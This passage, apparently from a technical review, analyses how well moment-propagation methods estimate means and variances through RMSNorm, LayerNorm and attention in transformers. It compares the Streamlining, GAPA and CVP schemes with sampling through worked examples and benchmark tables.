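To find the remaining error, write $s^2 = s_{\mathrm{rms}}^2(1 + \delta)$, where $\delta$ averages zero, and expand the reciprocal of the scale:

$$\frac1s \approx \frac{1}{s_{\mathrm{rms}}}\Big(1 - \tfrac12\delta + \tfrac38\delta^2\Big).$$

Let $c_i = x_i - \bar x$ for LayerNorm, or $c_i = x_i$ for RMSNorm. Multiplying by $c_i$ and averaging gives, to second order,

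$$E\!\left[\frac{c_i}{s}\right] \approx \frac{1}{s_{\mathrm{rms}}}\left[E[c_i]\Big(1 + \frac38\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s^2)}{s_{\mathrm{rms}}^4}\Big) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_i, s^2)}{2\,s_{\mathrm{rms}}^2}\right].$$

The term with 3/8 comes from the curvature of $1/s$. It enlarges every average by the same proportion, because a smaller scale increases the outputs more than a larger scale reduces them. The covariance term differs between coordinates, and it lowers the average of a coordinate that tends to be high when the scale is large, because the division shrinks its highest values most.

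For Gaussian inputs to RMSNorm with independent coordinates, $\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, r^2)$ is $2m_iv_i/D$. The covariance term shrinks the mean of normalised coordinate $i$ by a fraction $v_i/(D\,s_{\mathrm{rms}}^2)$, the coordinate's variance divided by the expected squared length of the input. This fraction is negligible for most coordinates in a wide layer.

The earlier example, with two Gaussian inputs of mean 1 and variances 4 and 1, is a severe test because the layer is very narrow. For RMSNorm, $r(m) = 1$ and $s_{\mathrm{rms}} = \sqrt{1 + 2.5} = 1.87$.

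| Method | Average outputs | Variances of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.459, 0.618 | 0.99, 0.42 |
| Constant $s(m)$ | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Constant $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ | 0.535, 0.535 | 1.14, 0.29 |
| $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ with both corrections | 0.450, 0.679 | |

Switching from $s(m)$ to $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ removes most of the error. A constant scale cannot make the two averages differ, because dividing both coordinates by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. The covariance term accounts for the difference. This expansion is much more accurate here than the one by Herrera-Esposito and Burge, which gave −0.07 for the first coordinate. They expand in the coordinate $x_i$ as well as in the rest of the squared length, and $x_i$ varies too much for that to be accurate.

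### When a few coordinates carry the variance

The curvature term depends on how many coordinates contribute to the variation in length. Suppose all of this variation comes from $k$ independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and equal variance. The squared scale then has relative variance $2/k$, and the curvature term is $3/(4k)$. This term affects the average output of any other coordinate with a small, fixed value, because that average is proportional to $E[1/s]$. The table compares the expansion with the exact result.

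| Coordinates carrying the variance | Relative standard deviation of $s^2$ | Curvature term | Exact error in $E[1/s]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 38% | 77% |
| 5 | 63% | 15% | 19% |
| 10 | 45% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| 50 | 20% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 768 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With a single such coordinate, $E[1/s]$ is infinite unless $\epsilon$ or the other coordinates keep the scale away from zero.

In trained language models, a few coordinates usually have more than an equal share of the variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this on 2,048 token vectors per model. On average, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the total variance (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together held about 19% (4% to 31%). If the coordinates were independent Gaussians with mean zero, shares like these would give a curvature term of roughly 0.8% for the average model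 and 2.5% at the upper end of both ranges. The case in which five coordinates hold all the variance is therefore much more extreme than these measurements.

Correlations can increase the error, because coordinates that vary together behave like a single coordinate. In the models that *Model Internal Sleuthing* found to be dominated by one or two directions, a single direction with half of the variance would give a curvature term of about 19%. But much of the variance in such models may come from a few tokens with very large activations. In that case, a Gaussian is the wrong description and the expansion is unreliable.

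### Two kinds of input

For example, let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors. Half of the inputs equal $u$, the other half equal $10v$, and the layer normalises each to length 1 (RMSNorm without the factor $\sqrt D$). The outputs are $u$ and $v$ equally often, so the true average output is $0.5u + 0.5v$.

The average input is $0.5u + 5v$, and the average squared length is $(1 + 100)/2 = 50.5$. Dividing the average input by $\sqrt{50.5} \approx 7.1$ gives $0.07u + 0.70v$. The mean network gives $0.10u + 0.995v$, which is no better. Dividing by any other constant also leaves the coefficient of $v$ ten times that of $u$, when the two should be equal.

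| Method | Coefficient of $u$ | Coefficient of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Constant $s(m)$ | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Constant $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ with both corrections | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Exact integral for a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | 0.22 | 0.68 |

The corrections have the right signs but are far too small for $u$, because the squared scale has a relative standard deviation of 98%. The exact Gaussian integral also fails, because a Gaussian with these moments puts most of its probability on inputs that never occur. Treating the two groups separately removes the error, as it did for the earlier outlier coordinate. Here this works even with the mean network.

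Trained transformers produce long vectors much like those in this example. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied "spike tokens", whose vectors have extreme values in a few coordinates, in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add these values, and blocks near the end cancel them. In between, they account for most of the vector's length. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary became spike tokens when placed first in a text. Some delimiters, such as full stops and line breaks, also become spike tokens. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports unusually long token vectors, especially at the start of the text, in every Llama, Phi and Qwen variant it displays.

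The first token is the easier case. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single layer in Qwen3-4B makes the first token's activations hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. The first token's length and direction then stay nearly the same through the middle layers and across different inputs, so a calculation that keeps separate moments for each position can use a constant scale for it. Pooling all positions would make the scale far too large for ordinary tokens. If one token in 100 is 100 times as long as the rest, it contributes 99% of the average squared length, and $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ is ten times the scale of an ordinary token.

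Delimiters are harder because their positions vary from text to text. Suppose that at some position, 1% of texts have a spiking full stop with vector $100v$, and the rest have an ordinary token with vector $u$. The true average after normalisation is $0.99u + 0.01v$, but using $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ gives about $0.10u + 0.10v$. A rare spike can therefore cause an even larger error than the equal mixture above, because it shrinks the contribution of almost every input tenfold.

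Two findings suggest that separating the groups may be practical. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one coordinate, in the same position for every input to a given model, controls whether a token develops these activations. They appear when its value is above a threshold, or below one in some models, so a calculation could split the inputs by that coordinate alone. Sun and colleagues also found that RMSNorm maps different spike tokens to almost the same vector, which makes the group's average output easy to estimate. The calculation would still need the probability of a spike, which Gaussian closure may estimate poorly.

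These activations also depend partly on the model's architecture. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding a second RMSNorm to the output of each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The modified model predicted text slightly better than the standard one.

### Testing the LayerNorm rule

Wieczorek and colleagues compared the two constants with sampling in a synthetic test and on trained models. In the synthetic test, they drew the means from a standard Gaussian and the variances uniformly between 0 and 5, then ran 4,000 samples through LayerNorm. The output means and variances calculated with $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ closely matched the sampled ones. Those calculated with $s(m)$ had larger errors, which grew with the input variance.

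The formula for $E[s^2]$ predicts the size of this gap. With these settings, $s^2(m)$ is about 1 and the average variance is 2.5, so $E[s^2]$ is about 3.5. Using the constant $s(m)$ instead of $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ therefore makes the means 1.9 times as large and the variances 3.5 times as large. The paper's main text describes the variance from $s(m)$ as too low, but its appendix describes it as too high, which agrees with the algebra.

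The test on trained models used the means and variances that the method had calculated for the activations entering each LayerNorm, with 200 samples drawn for each. The constant $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ was again closer than $s(m)$ to the sampled results in every model. This is good evidence for choosing $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$, but weaker evidence that a constant scale is accurate in a real network. The method tracks only variances and assumes Gaussian activations, so the samples contain neither correlated coordinates nor spikes, and in a wide layer nearly all of them have the same scale. The samples also reflect noise in the weights, which doesn't show how much the scale changes from one text to another.

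Using $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ instead of $s(m)$ also helped in complete networks. Coverage, the share of inputs a model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 0.5%, averaged 19.1% with $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ and 16.3% with $s(m)$ over six image and image-and-text benchmarks, each with a standard error of 0.4 points. At an error rate of 1%, the figures were 28.7% and 26.0%. Calibration error was slightly worse with $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$, at 2.19% against 2.06%. So $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ improved the ranking of answers by confidence but not the match between confidence and accuracy. This may be because both versions also rescale the variances with factors fitted to held-out data. Those factors can correct for a variance that is consistently too large, but they can't directly correct the means.

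### How much the norm varies in practice

The norm of a token vector is its length, which equals $\sqrt D$ times the scale in RMSNorm. If the norm's standard deviation is a small fraction $c$ of its mean, the squared norm has a relative standard deviation of about $2c$, so the curvature term is about $1.5c^2$. The error is therefore about 1.5% when $c = 0.1$ and 14% when $c = 0.3$.

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) reported an early measurement of how much the norm varies in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. They argued that training should favour steady norms when separate parts of a vector encode, for example, a token's position and the word. An attention head that reads only the position still receives it divided by the norm of the whole vector, so the word interferes unless that norm is constant. In a small transformer trained to add numbers,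 90% of the norms lay within 20% of the median, after weighting tokens by the attention they received and excluding the start token. The spread was much wider when they moved normalisation to after the query, key and value projections, which removes the reason for a constant norm.

Menary and colleagues also found that random changes of 1% to the lengths of the queries, keys and attention outputs in every layer reduced accuracy by about 10%. The drop came mainly from heads that spread their attention, while heads that put nearly all their attention on one token were stable. A small error in scale can therefore matter, at least in a model that has to do exact arithmetic. Random errors are probably more harmful than a constant factor, because they change which keys look largest.

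*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found a small relative spread of norms within each layer of seven language models. The spread fell with width $d$ as $d^{-0.50 \pm 0.18}$, which agrees with the $1/\sqrt d$ expected for independent coordinates. But the exponent alone doesn't determine the size of the spread, because a model with correlated coordinates can follow the same law with a larger constant.

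*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports moderate spreads in norm for Llama and Qwen models and much larger ones for Gemma, which also normalises the outputs of its blocks. Norms depended strongly on position within the prompt, but for most instruction-tuned models they were nearly constant across the tokens the model generated. The dependence on position is another reason to calculate a separate scale for each position.

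How a model is trained can matter even more. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) reports norms for 20,480 tokens in small looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. The table also lists the error implied by each spread. For the addition model, the standard deviation is estimated from the 90% range by assuming the norms are Gaussian.

| Model | Relative standard deviation of the norm | Curvature term |
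|---|---|---|
| Addition model | about 12% | 2% |
| Looped, 44 million parameters, loss after the last loop only | 16% | 4% |
| Looped, 129 million parameters, loss after the last loop only | 31% | 14% |
| Looped, 44 million parameters, loss after every loop | 177% | expansion fails |

In the last model, the median norm is 2,986 but the mean is 63,347, because a small share of tokens have norms above 100,000. The root-mean-square norm is about 129,000, so using it as the constant scale would make a typical token 43 times too small after normalisation.

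None of these spreads includes the covariance term, which depends on whether the scale varies with the content of the text. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) suggests that it does. In Qwen3 models, norms were consistently larger when the model reasoned step by step than when it answered directly, and the gap grew in later layers. The norm also rose and fell across layers with internal features linked to reasoning. A constant scale would therefore overestimate the average of such features after normalisation, since they are strongest where the true divisor is largest.

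### Freezing the scale in GPT-2

Interpretability researchers often freeze the scale to make a network easier to analyse. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this in every layer of GPT-2 Small at once, replacing each scale with its average over a few texts. Earlier work had found that the scale varied little except at the first token and at the markers between texts, but the loss still rose from its usual value of about 3 to far above 20, or the model gave no valid output.

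This result shows that small errors can build up over many layers, but the problem is less severe for moment propagation. In a frozen network, nothing corrects activations that drift to a larger scale, so the drift carries over to the next layer. Moment propagation recalculates $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ at each layer, which corrects drift that all inputs share but not drift that differs between inputs.

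Networks can learn to work with a constant scale. Heimersheim fixed the scale in one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each step, at first with a separate constant for the first token. The final loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept normal LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the procedure to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the loss rose by about 0.03. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reached similar losses by gradually removing every LayerNorm except the last.

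The retrained networks succeed partly because their norms become steadier. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the first token normally grows from about 500 to 3,600, but in the version without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues penalised uneven scales during training, though they saw the same change without the penalty. A constant scale is therefore accurate for the retrained networks, but this doesn't show that it is accurate for the originals.

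The original GPT-2 models also make some use of the varying scale. A few "confidence neurons" in the last block affect all output logits about equally and act mainly by changing the final scale. A larger scale shrinks every logit, which makes the prediction less certain. In GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, these neurons had no effect and the model became overconfident, with its calibration error rising from 0.002 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues also calculated how much each attention head in the original GPT-2 Small contributes to the logit of the correct token, first holding the final scale fixed and then letting it change when they removed the head. The two results differed by 49% of the average contribution.

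## What happens when the approximations are chained through a whole transformer?

Three published schemes carry a mean and a variance for every activation through the layers of a transformer. In the worked example below, the best of them estimates the mean output of one block to within 1%, but its variance is about a third of the correct value. On complete networks, the same scheme produces useful confidence estimates with as much computation as two to three ordinary runs. But it relies on correction factors fitted to labelled data, so its good scores are not evidence that the calculated moments were accurate.

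### Three schemes for one block

A typical transformer block normalises its input, applies attention and adds the result back to the input. It then normalises again, applies a small two-layer network (the MLP) and adds that result too:

$$u = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad \text{output} = u + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(u)).$$

The two additions are residual connections.

Streamlining (Li and colleagues) and Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP, Wieczorek and colleagues) both treat a trained network's weights as random. Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA, Bergna and colleagues) treats the activation functions as uncertain instead. The variance that GAPA adds at an activation function grows as the input moves away from values seen in training. The mean stays equal to the original function, so the network's predictions don't change.

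In a transformer, all three schemes track a variance for each coordinate and drop the covariances. For a linear layer with independent random weights, the variance of an output is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_i) = \sum_j \Big[E[W_{ij}]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j) + \mathrm{Var}(W_{ij})\big(E[x_j]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x_j)\big)\Big] + \mathrm{Var}(b_i).$$

GAPA has fixed weights, so it needs only the first term in the brackets. For attention, all three compute the weights $a_j$ from the mean queries and keys and hold them fixed:

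$$E[y] = \sum_j a_j\,E[v_j], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_j a_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v_j).$$

The schemes differ in the other steps.

| Step | Streamlining | GAPA (variant A) | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale that divides the mean | Scale of the mean input | Scale of the mean input | Root of the expected squared scale |
| Scale that divides the standard deviation | Scale of the mean input | Root of the expected squared scale | Root of the expected squared scale |
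| Activation function | First-order delta method | First-order delta method | Gaussian moments, exact for ReLU and GELU |
| Correction fitted to labelled data | One factor for the output variance | None | A factor for each key layer |

Only CVP lets the variance affect the mean before the final output. In the other two schemes, every mean inside the network is the same as in the mean network.

The last softmax, which turns logits into class probabilities, is a smaller problem than attention because it is applied only once per prediction. Streamlining uses a probit formula for this step. CVP draws samples from the calculated Gaussian over the logits and averages the resulting probabilities, without running the network again.

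### One block in numbers

Suppose two tokens have very wide vectors whose coordinates are all independent Gaussians with mean 1 and variance 0.5. The weights are known, the normalisation is RMSNorm, and the first token puts 75% of its attention on itself and 25% on the other token. To keep the arithmetic simple, the values equal the normalised vectors, and the MLP subtracts 0.5 from each normalised coordinate, applies a ReLU and adds the result back to that coordinate. The table gives the mean and variance of one coordinate of the first token after each step. It leaves out the fitted corrections and the extra variance that GAPA adds at activation functions. The last column includes all covariances and is exact in the limit of infinite width.

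| After | Streamlining | GAPA (variant A) | CVP | Covariances kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First RMSNorm | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.82, 0.33 | 0.82, 0.33 |
| Attention | 1.00, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.21 | 0.82, 0.21 | 0.82, 0.21 |
| First addition | 2.00, 0.81 | 2.00, 0.71 | 1.82, 0.71 | 1.82, 1.32 |
| Second RMSNorm | 1.00, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.15 | 0.91, 0.18 | 0.85, 0.29 |
| ReLU | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.15 | 0.44, 0.13 | 0.43, 0.18 |
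| Second addition | 2.50, 1.02 | 2.50, 0.86 | 2.26, 0.84 | 2.25, 2.41 |

CVP gets the mean almost exactly right, while the other two overestimate it by 11%. All three variances are far too low at the end. The error starts at the first addition, where the attention output is added to the input. Most of the attention output here is a copy of the input, so the two are positively correlated, but the schemes add their variances as if they were independent.

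Adding the variances can also overestimate the total. If the value matrix reversed the sign of every coordinate, attention would cancel part of the input. The correct variance after the first addition would be 0.10, but adding the variances would still give 0.71. In a wide layer with random weights, a coordinate contributes little to its own update, so independence is a reasonable guess. Training can change that, and Li and colleagues call the assumption "potentially harmful".

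### Exact moments for residual layers

Kuang and Lin remove this error for layers of the form $g(Ax + b) + Cx + d$, where $g$ is the activation function and $Cx$ is the part that bypasses it. Write $p = Ax + b$ for the input to the activation function. The covariance of two outputs is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g(p_i), g(p_j)) + \mathrm{Cov}(g(p_i), (Cx)_j) + \mathrm{Cov}((Cx)_i, g(p_j)) + (C\Sigma C^{\top})_{ij}.$$

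A scheme that assumes independence drops the two middle terms. For Gaussian $x$, Stein's lemma gives them exactly:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g(p_i), (Cx)_j) = E[g'(p_i)]\,(A\Sigma C^{\top})_{ij}.$$

For a ReLU, the average slope $E[g']$ is the probability that its input is positive. At the second addition in the example, this probability is 0.741, and the covariance between the ReLU's input and the bypass is 0.614. Their product, 0.455, enters the variance twice, so the cross terms contribute 0.91 to the final variance of 2.41.

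The formula covers layers without attention or normalisation. If we treat the normaliser scale as constant, we can absorb it into $A$, and the same terms then apply to the MLP half of a transformer block. The attention half is linear once we also fix the attention weights, so its cross terms need only the covariances between tokens. The obstacle in both halves is storing those covariances.

### Letting the attention weights vary

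Bergna and colleagues also derived a version of GAPA with random attention weights, which they call variant B. It begins with the variance of a logit. Writing $q_c$ and $k_c$ for the mean coordinates of the query and key,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \frac{1}{d_k}\sum_c \Big[q_c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(k_c) + k_c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_c) + \mathrm{Var}(q_c)\,\mathrm{Var}(k_c)\Big].$$

The first-order delta rule for softmax then gives a variance for each attention weight, and the variance of the output is

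$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_j \Big[\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,E[v_j]^2 + a_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v_j) + \mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\mathrm{Var}(v_j)\Big].$$

Variant A keeps only the middle term. Bergna and colleagues chose it because it is much faster and because variant B's variances can grow quickly with depth. Their paper gives no figures for the growth, but the formulas show how it arises. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the coordinates of the query, keys and values are all independent, with mean 1 and variance $v$. Both tokens have the same mean logit, so each gets a fixed weight of one half.

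| Variance $v$ | Output variance, variant A | Output variance, variant B | Possible range of the true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 2 to 4 |

Doubling the input variance from 2 to 4 multiplies variant B's output variance by 4.6, because the logit variance contains a product of two variances and the output formula multiplies by another variance. The true variance cannot exceed $v$, because attention returns a weighted average of the values. Variant B can exceed this limit because it treats the two attention weights as independent, although they always add up to 1. In this example the two values also have the same mean, so moving attention from one token to the other does not change the average output, but variant B still adds variance for the move.

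Normalisation limits the growth in variance. Under GAPA's rule for RMSNorm, the layer's average output variance is always below 1 before the trained weights $\gamma$ are applied. But $\gamma$ and the query and key matrices can increase it again before it reaches the logits. Bergna and colleagues suggest that full covariances could prevent the compounding, but they consider these intractable for a model the size of a language model. They think a low-rank approximation would still allow compounding if it had too few directions, and would also be intractable if it had enough.

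The full covariance matrix for a single layer of a base-size vision transformer, which keeps 768 numbers for each of 196 image patches, would take about 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. For a 10,000-token text in Llama 3.2 3B, which keeps 3,072 numbers per token, it would take nearly four petabytes.

### How errors build up between blocks

The two tokens in the worked example start out independent, but after one attention layer they no longer are, because both contain parts of the same vectors. Random weights create correlations even sooner, since every token passes through the same weight matrix. If two tokens have fixed vectors of equal length and the random weights have equal variances, the correlation between their outputs in a given coordinate is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

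This can make the variance after attention far too small. Suppose a head averages evenly over 100 tokens whose values each have variance 1 and pairwise correlation 0.5. The average has variance 0.505, but the rule that all three schemes use gives 0.01, which is about 50 times too low. The next layer then receives the wrong variance. In CVP this also affects the mean, because the normalisation and the activation function both use the variance to calculate the mean.

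Gaussian closure adds an error at each layer. Kuang and Lin bound the total error for smooth activation functions. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most a constant that depends on the size of the weights, then adds a new local error. For a fixed network, the total shrinks as fast as the local errors do when the input noise gets smaller. The bound can become too loose to be useful as depth grows. If the constant were 2 for each of 24 layers, the bound would be about 17 million times the local error. Real errors may be much smaller than this worst case.

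A more accurate rule for one layer does not necessarily improve the whole chain. Li and colleagues compared linearised activation functions with moment matching on four small image tasks, both without correlations between weights. On handwritten digits, moment matching had an accuracy of 94.9% and a calibration error of 49.8%, against 97.6% and 2.7% for the linear rule. At that accuracy, a calibration error of 49.8% means the classifier was far too unsure of its answers. Kuang and Lin kept all the covariances and matched the moments exactly. On random networks with large input variance, their typical divergence from the correct Gaussian was tens to thousands of times smaller than that of common alternatives. The two studies used different networks and measures, but they suggest that exact moments are most useful when the covariances are also right.

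### Tests on the last few layers

The published transformer tests of Streamlining and GAPA provide little evidence about long chains. Li and colleagues made weights random in only the last two blocks of a vision transformer and the last four of GPT-2, and in either the attention layers or the MLPs, not both. This worked well in the vision transformer. With random attention layers and one of their two methods for fitting the weight distribution, calibration error on CIFAR-100 was 2.3%, compared with 4.7% for an average of 50 samples, at the same accuracy.

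Streamlining did poorly on GPT-2. On a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same, it was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for sampling and 72.0% for a method that linearises the whole network in its weights at once. On another two-way task, its average loss was 0.694, about the same as the 0.693 from answering "50%" every time. Across accuracy, loss and calibration error on three tasks, Streamlining beat sampling in only four of the nine comparisons, although the paper describes its GPT-2 results as systematically better than sampling. Streamlining's mean logits are the same as those of the linearisation method, so the lost accuracy presumably comes from the variances, since dividing each logit by its own probit factor can change which one is largest.

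Bergna and colleagues evaluated GAPA on Llama 3.2 3B by testing whether its uncertainty could distinguish Wikipedia text from other web text. It did so better than any single rescaling of the logits. For the main result, they placed the uncertain activation functions at layer 27 of the model's 28 layers, so the variance passed through very little of the network.

### CVP on whole networks

Wieczorek and colleagues ran the most demanding test. They trained the networks with IVON, which gives every weight a mean and a variance. They then compared CVP with the mean network, Streamlining and averages of two or four samples. The models were two vision transformers (ViTs), two transformers that read images and text together (ViLT and BEiT-3), and a ResNet-50, which has no attention. The test data included VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and NLVR2, where the task is to decide whether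 a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs.

The table shows coverage (the share of inputs a model could answer) at an error rate of 0.5%.

| Model and task | Mean network | 2 samples | 4 samples | Streamlining | CVP | Time for CVP, in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ViT, CIFAR-10 | 16.8% | 15.3% | 16.1% | 19.9% | 20.2% | 2.2 |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 39.2% | 43.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% | 45.1% | 2.6 |
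| ViLT, VQAv2 | 2.4% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 2.2 |
| BEiT-3, VQAv2 | 13.8% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 17.3% | 2.3 |
| BEiT-3, NLVR2 | 8.5% | 10.7% | 14.0% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 2.5 |

CVP has the highest coverage in every row. Its lead over four samples is clear for the small ViT and for BEiT-3 on VQAv2, but within the margin of error in the other three rows. On NLVR2 the standard error is 2.6 points. CVP needs about twice the memory of an ordinary run because it stores a variance next to every weight and activation.

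CVP's advantage in calibration error is less certain. Over all six benchmarks, the error averaged 2.06% for CVP, 2.16% for four samples and 5.42% for the mean network. But Wieczorek and colleagues fitted CVP's correction factors on labelled examples and made no such correction to the samples. Temperature scaling, which divides all the mean network's logits by one fitted number, reduced that network's error to 2.98% without propagating any variance. For ViLT, four samples were still better calibrated than CVP, at 2.06% against 3.69%.

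### What the correction factors do

CVP multiplies the variance by a fitted factor before each activation function and normalisation layer, and again at the logits. A 12-block transformer has about two dozen of these factors. After training the network, Wieczorek and colleagues froze its weights and chose the factors that minimised the loss on held-out labelled examples.

To find out how much the factors contribute, Wieczorek and colleagues removed parts of the method and averaged the results over all six benchmarks. The area in the table is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It measures how well a model ranks its answers by confidence. (The full method's scores differ slightly from the averages above because the paper reports this comparison separately.)

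| Version | Area | Coverage at 0.5% error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVP | 6.20 | 19.1% | 2.19% |
| CVP with linearised activation functions | 6.29 | 17.4% | 3.52% |
| CVP with one factor, at the output | 6.48 | 16.6% | 2.24% |
| CVP with no factors | 6.46 | 17.2% | 4.06% |
| Streamlining with a factor per layer | 6.35 | 15.6% | 2.87% |
| Streamlining with one factor, at the output | 6.39 | 15.4% | 2.83% |
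| Streamlining with no factors | 6.39 | 14.9% | 5.24% |

Without any factors, CVP still has higher coverage at low error than Streamlining, so its rules contribute something. But its overall ranking is slightly worse, with an area of 6.46 against 6.39, so its advantage in overall ranking depends on the per-layer factors. These help CVP much more than Streamlining because they can change CVP's means, which makes them extra trainable parameters that adjust the network's predictions. For example, a ReLU whose input has mean 1 and variance 4 has an average output of 1.396. Multiplying the variance by a factor of one quarter lowers that average to 1.083.

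For BEiT-3, the fitted factor at the logits exceeded 100 on NLVR2 and was below 0.1 on VQAv2, even though the architecture and propagation rules were the same. This means the standard deviation was multiplied by more than 10 on NLVR2 and divided by more than 3 on VQAv2. Streamlining's factors at the logits stayed much closer to 1.

A large factor could mean that the calculated variance was badly wrong, or that the correct variance does not give the best predictions. The factor can't distinguish these cases because it is fitted to the labels, not to a sampled variance. Suppose a two-class model has a logit difference with mean 2 and variance 4, and CVP calculates both perfectly. The average probability of the first class is then 0.775. If the first class is correct for 84.5% of such inputs, the fitted factor will be about one quarter, because a variance of 1 gives 0.845. The score improves,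 but the variance is now four times smaller than the variance that random weights produce in the logit difference. Fitting to the labels corrects for errors in the weight distribution and in the propagation together, so the factor does not show which was wrong.

This hardly matters for a classifier that abstains when confidence is low, since the aim is good confidence scores, but it matters a great deal for estimating a network's average output, because a direct test would compare the uncorrected moments at each layer with those from many full runs of the network. The benchmark results do not include that comparison. The separate LayerNorm test comes closer, but it checks one layer at a time and uses incoming moments computed by CVP.

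### Random weights and varied inputs

In the CVP experiments, only the network's weights varied, and by little enough that the mean network was about as accurate (78.4%) as an average of four samples (78.1%). Fixing the attention weights is a reasonable approximation there because the mean queries and keys are still specific to the input.

An average over inputs is much harder. Suppose an attention head looks for whichever of two earlier tokens matches the current one. The match is the first token in half of the texts and the second in the other half. The value is 1 for the matching token and 0 for the other, and the logits differ so much that the match gets nearly all the attention. The head's output is then close to 1 in every text. But the two tokens have the same mean key across texts, so the fixed weights are one half each. Their mean values are also one half, and all three schemes return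 a mean output of 0.5 with a variance of 0.125, when the correct mean is about 1 and the correct variance is about 0. Rescaling the variances can't fix this, because the mean queries and keys don't show which token matches.

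## Do these estimates beat sampling?

An approximation formula is useful only if sampling can't reach the same accuracy with less computation. For a single attention weight, the best formulas beat sampling easily. In the two-token example, the probit formula is as accurate as an average of about 23,000 random draws. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also beaten sampling on whole networks that are wide and have few layers and random weights. The evidence for trained attention is much weaker. A 2024 estimator that covers a trained attention head from input to output was, on average, no more accurate than an estimate from 400 samples.

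### The break-even rule

Suppose the output of one run has standard deviation $\tau$. An average of $N$ runs then has a mean squared error of $\tau^2/N$. A formula makes the same error $b$ every time, so its squared error is $b^2$. The two are equal when

$$N = \left(\frac{\tau}{b}\right)^2.$$

In the running two-token example, the logit difference has mean 2 and variance 4. The first token's weight has variance 0.062, so $\tau$ is about 0.249.

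| Formula for the average weight | Error | Equivalent number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| First-order delta (mean network) | 0.1056 | 6 |
| Second-order delta | 0.0543 | 21 |
| Probit form, $c = 3/\pi^2$ | 0.0179 | 190 |
| Probit form, $c = 0.368$ | 0.0059 | 1,800 |
| Probit form, $c = \pi/8$ | 0.0016 | 23,000 |

Because the error is squared, halving it makes a formula worth four times as many samples.

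The formula also takes computation. If it takes as much as $C$ runs, it is the better choice only for budgets between $C$ and $(\tau/b)^2$ runs. With a smaller budget we can't afford the formula, and with a larger one sampling is more accurate. For the two-token weight, $C$ is about 1, so the probit formula wins over a huge range. (Numerical integration beats both here, since 21 evenly spaced points give five correct decimal places.)

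Carrying a full covariance takes about as much computation as one run per neuron in a layer, so at width $n$ its error must be below $\tau/\sqrt{n}$ to beat sampling. For a width of 1,000, that is about 3% of $\tau$. A method that keeps only variances can beat sampling with a much larger error. CVP takes as much computation as two to three runs, so the relevant comparison was with averages of two and four samples.

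A small error doesn't show that an estimate beats sampling if the output hardly varies, because sampling is then accurate too. With 1,024 independent logits of standard deviation 1, treating the softmax denominator as constant gave a low-logit token's average weight to within 0.2%. But the weight varies by only about 4%, so about 600 samples would give the same accuracy.

We can also estimate the error of a sample mean from the spread of the samples, but a formula gives no such estimate of its bias. Detecting a bias of $b$ by sampling takes at least about $(\tau/b)^2$ runs, which are the runs the formula was meant to avoid. The check is worthwhile only if we then use the formula on many similar cases.

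### The matching sampling principle

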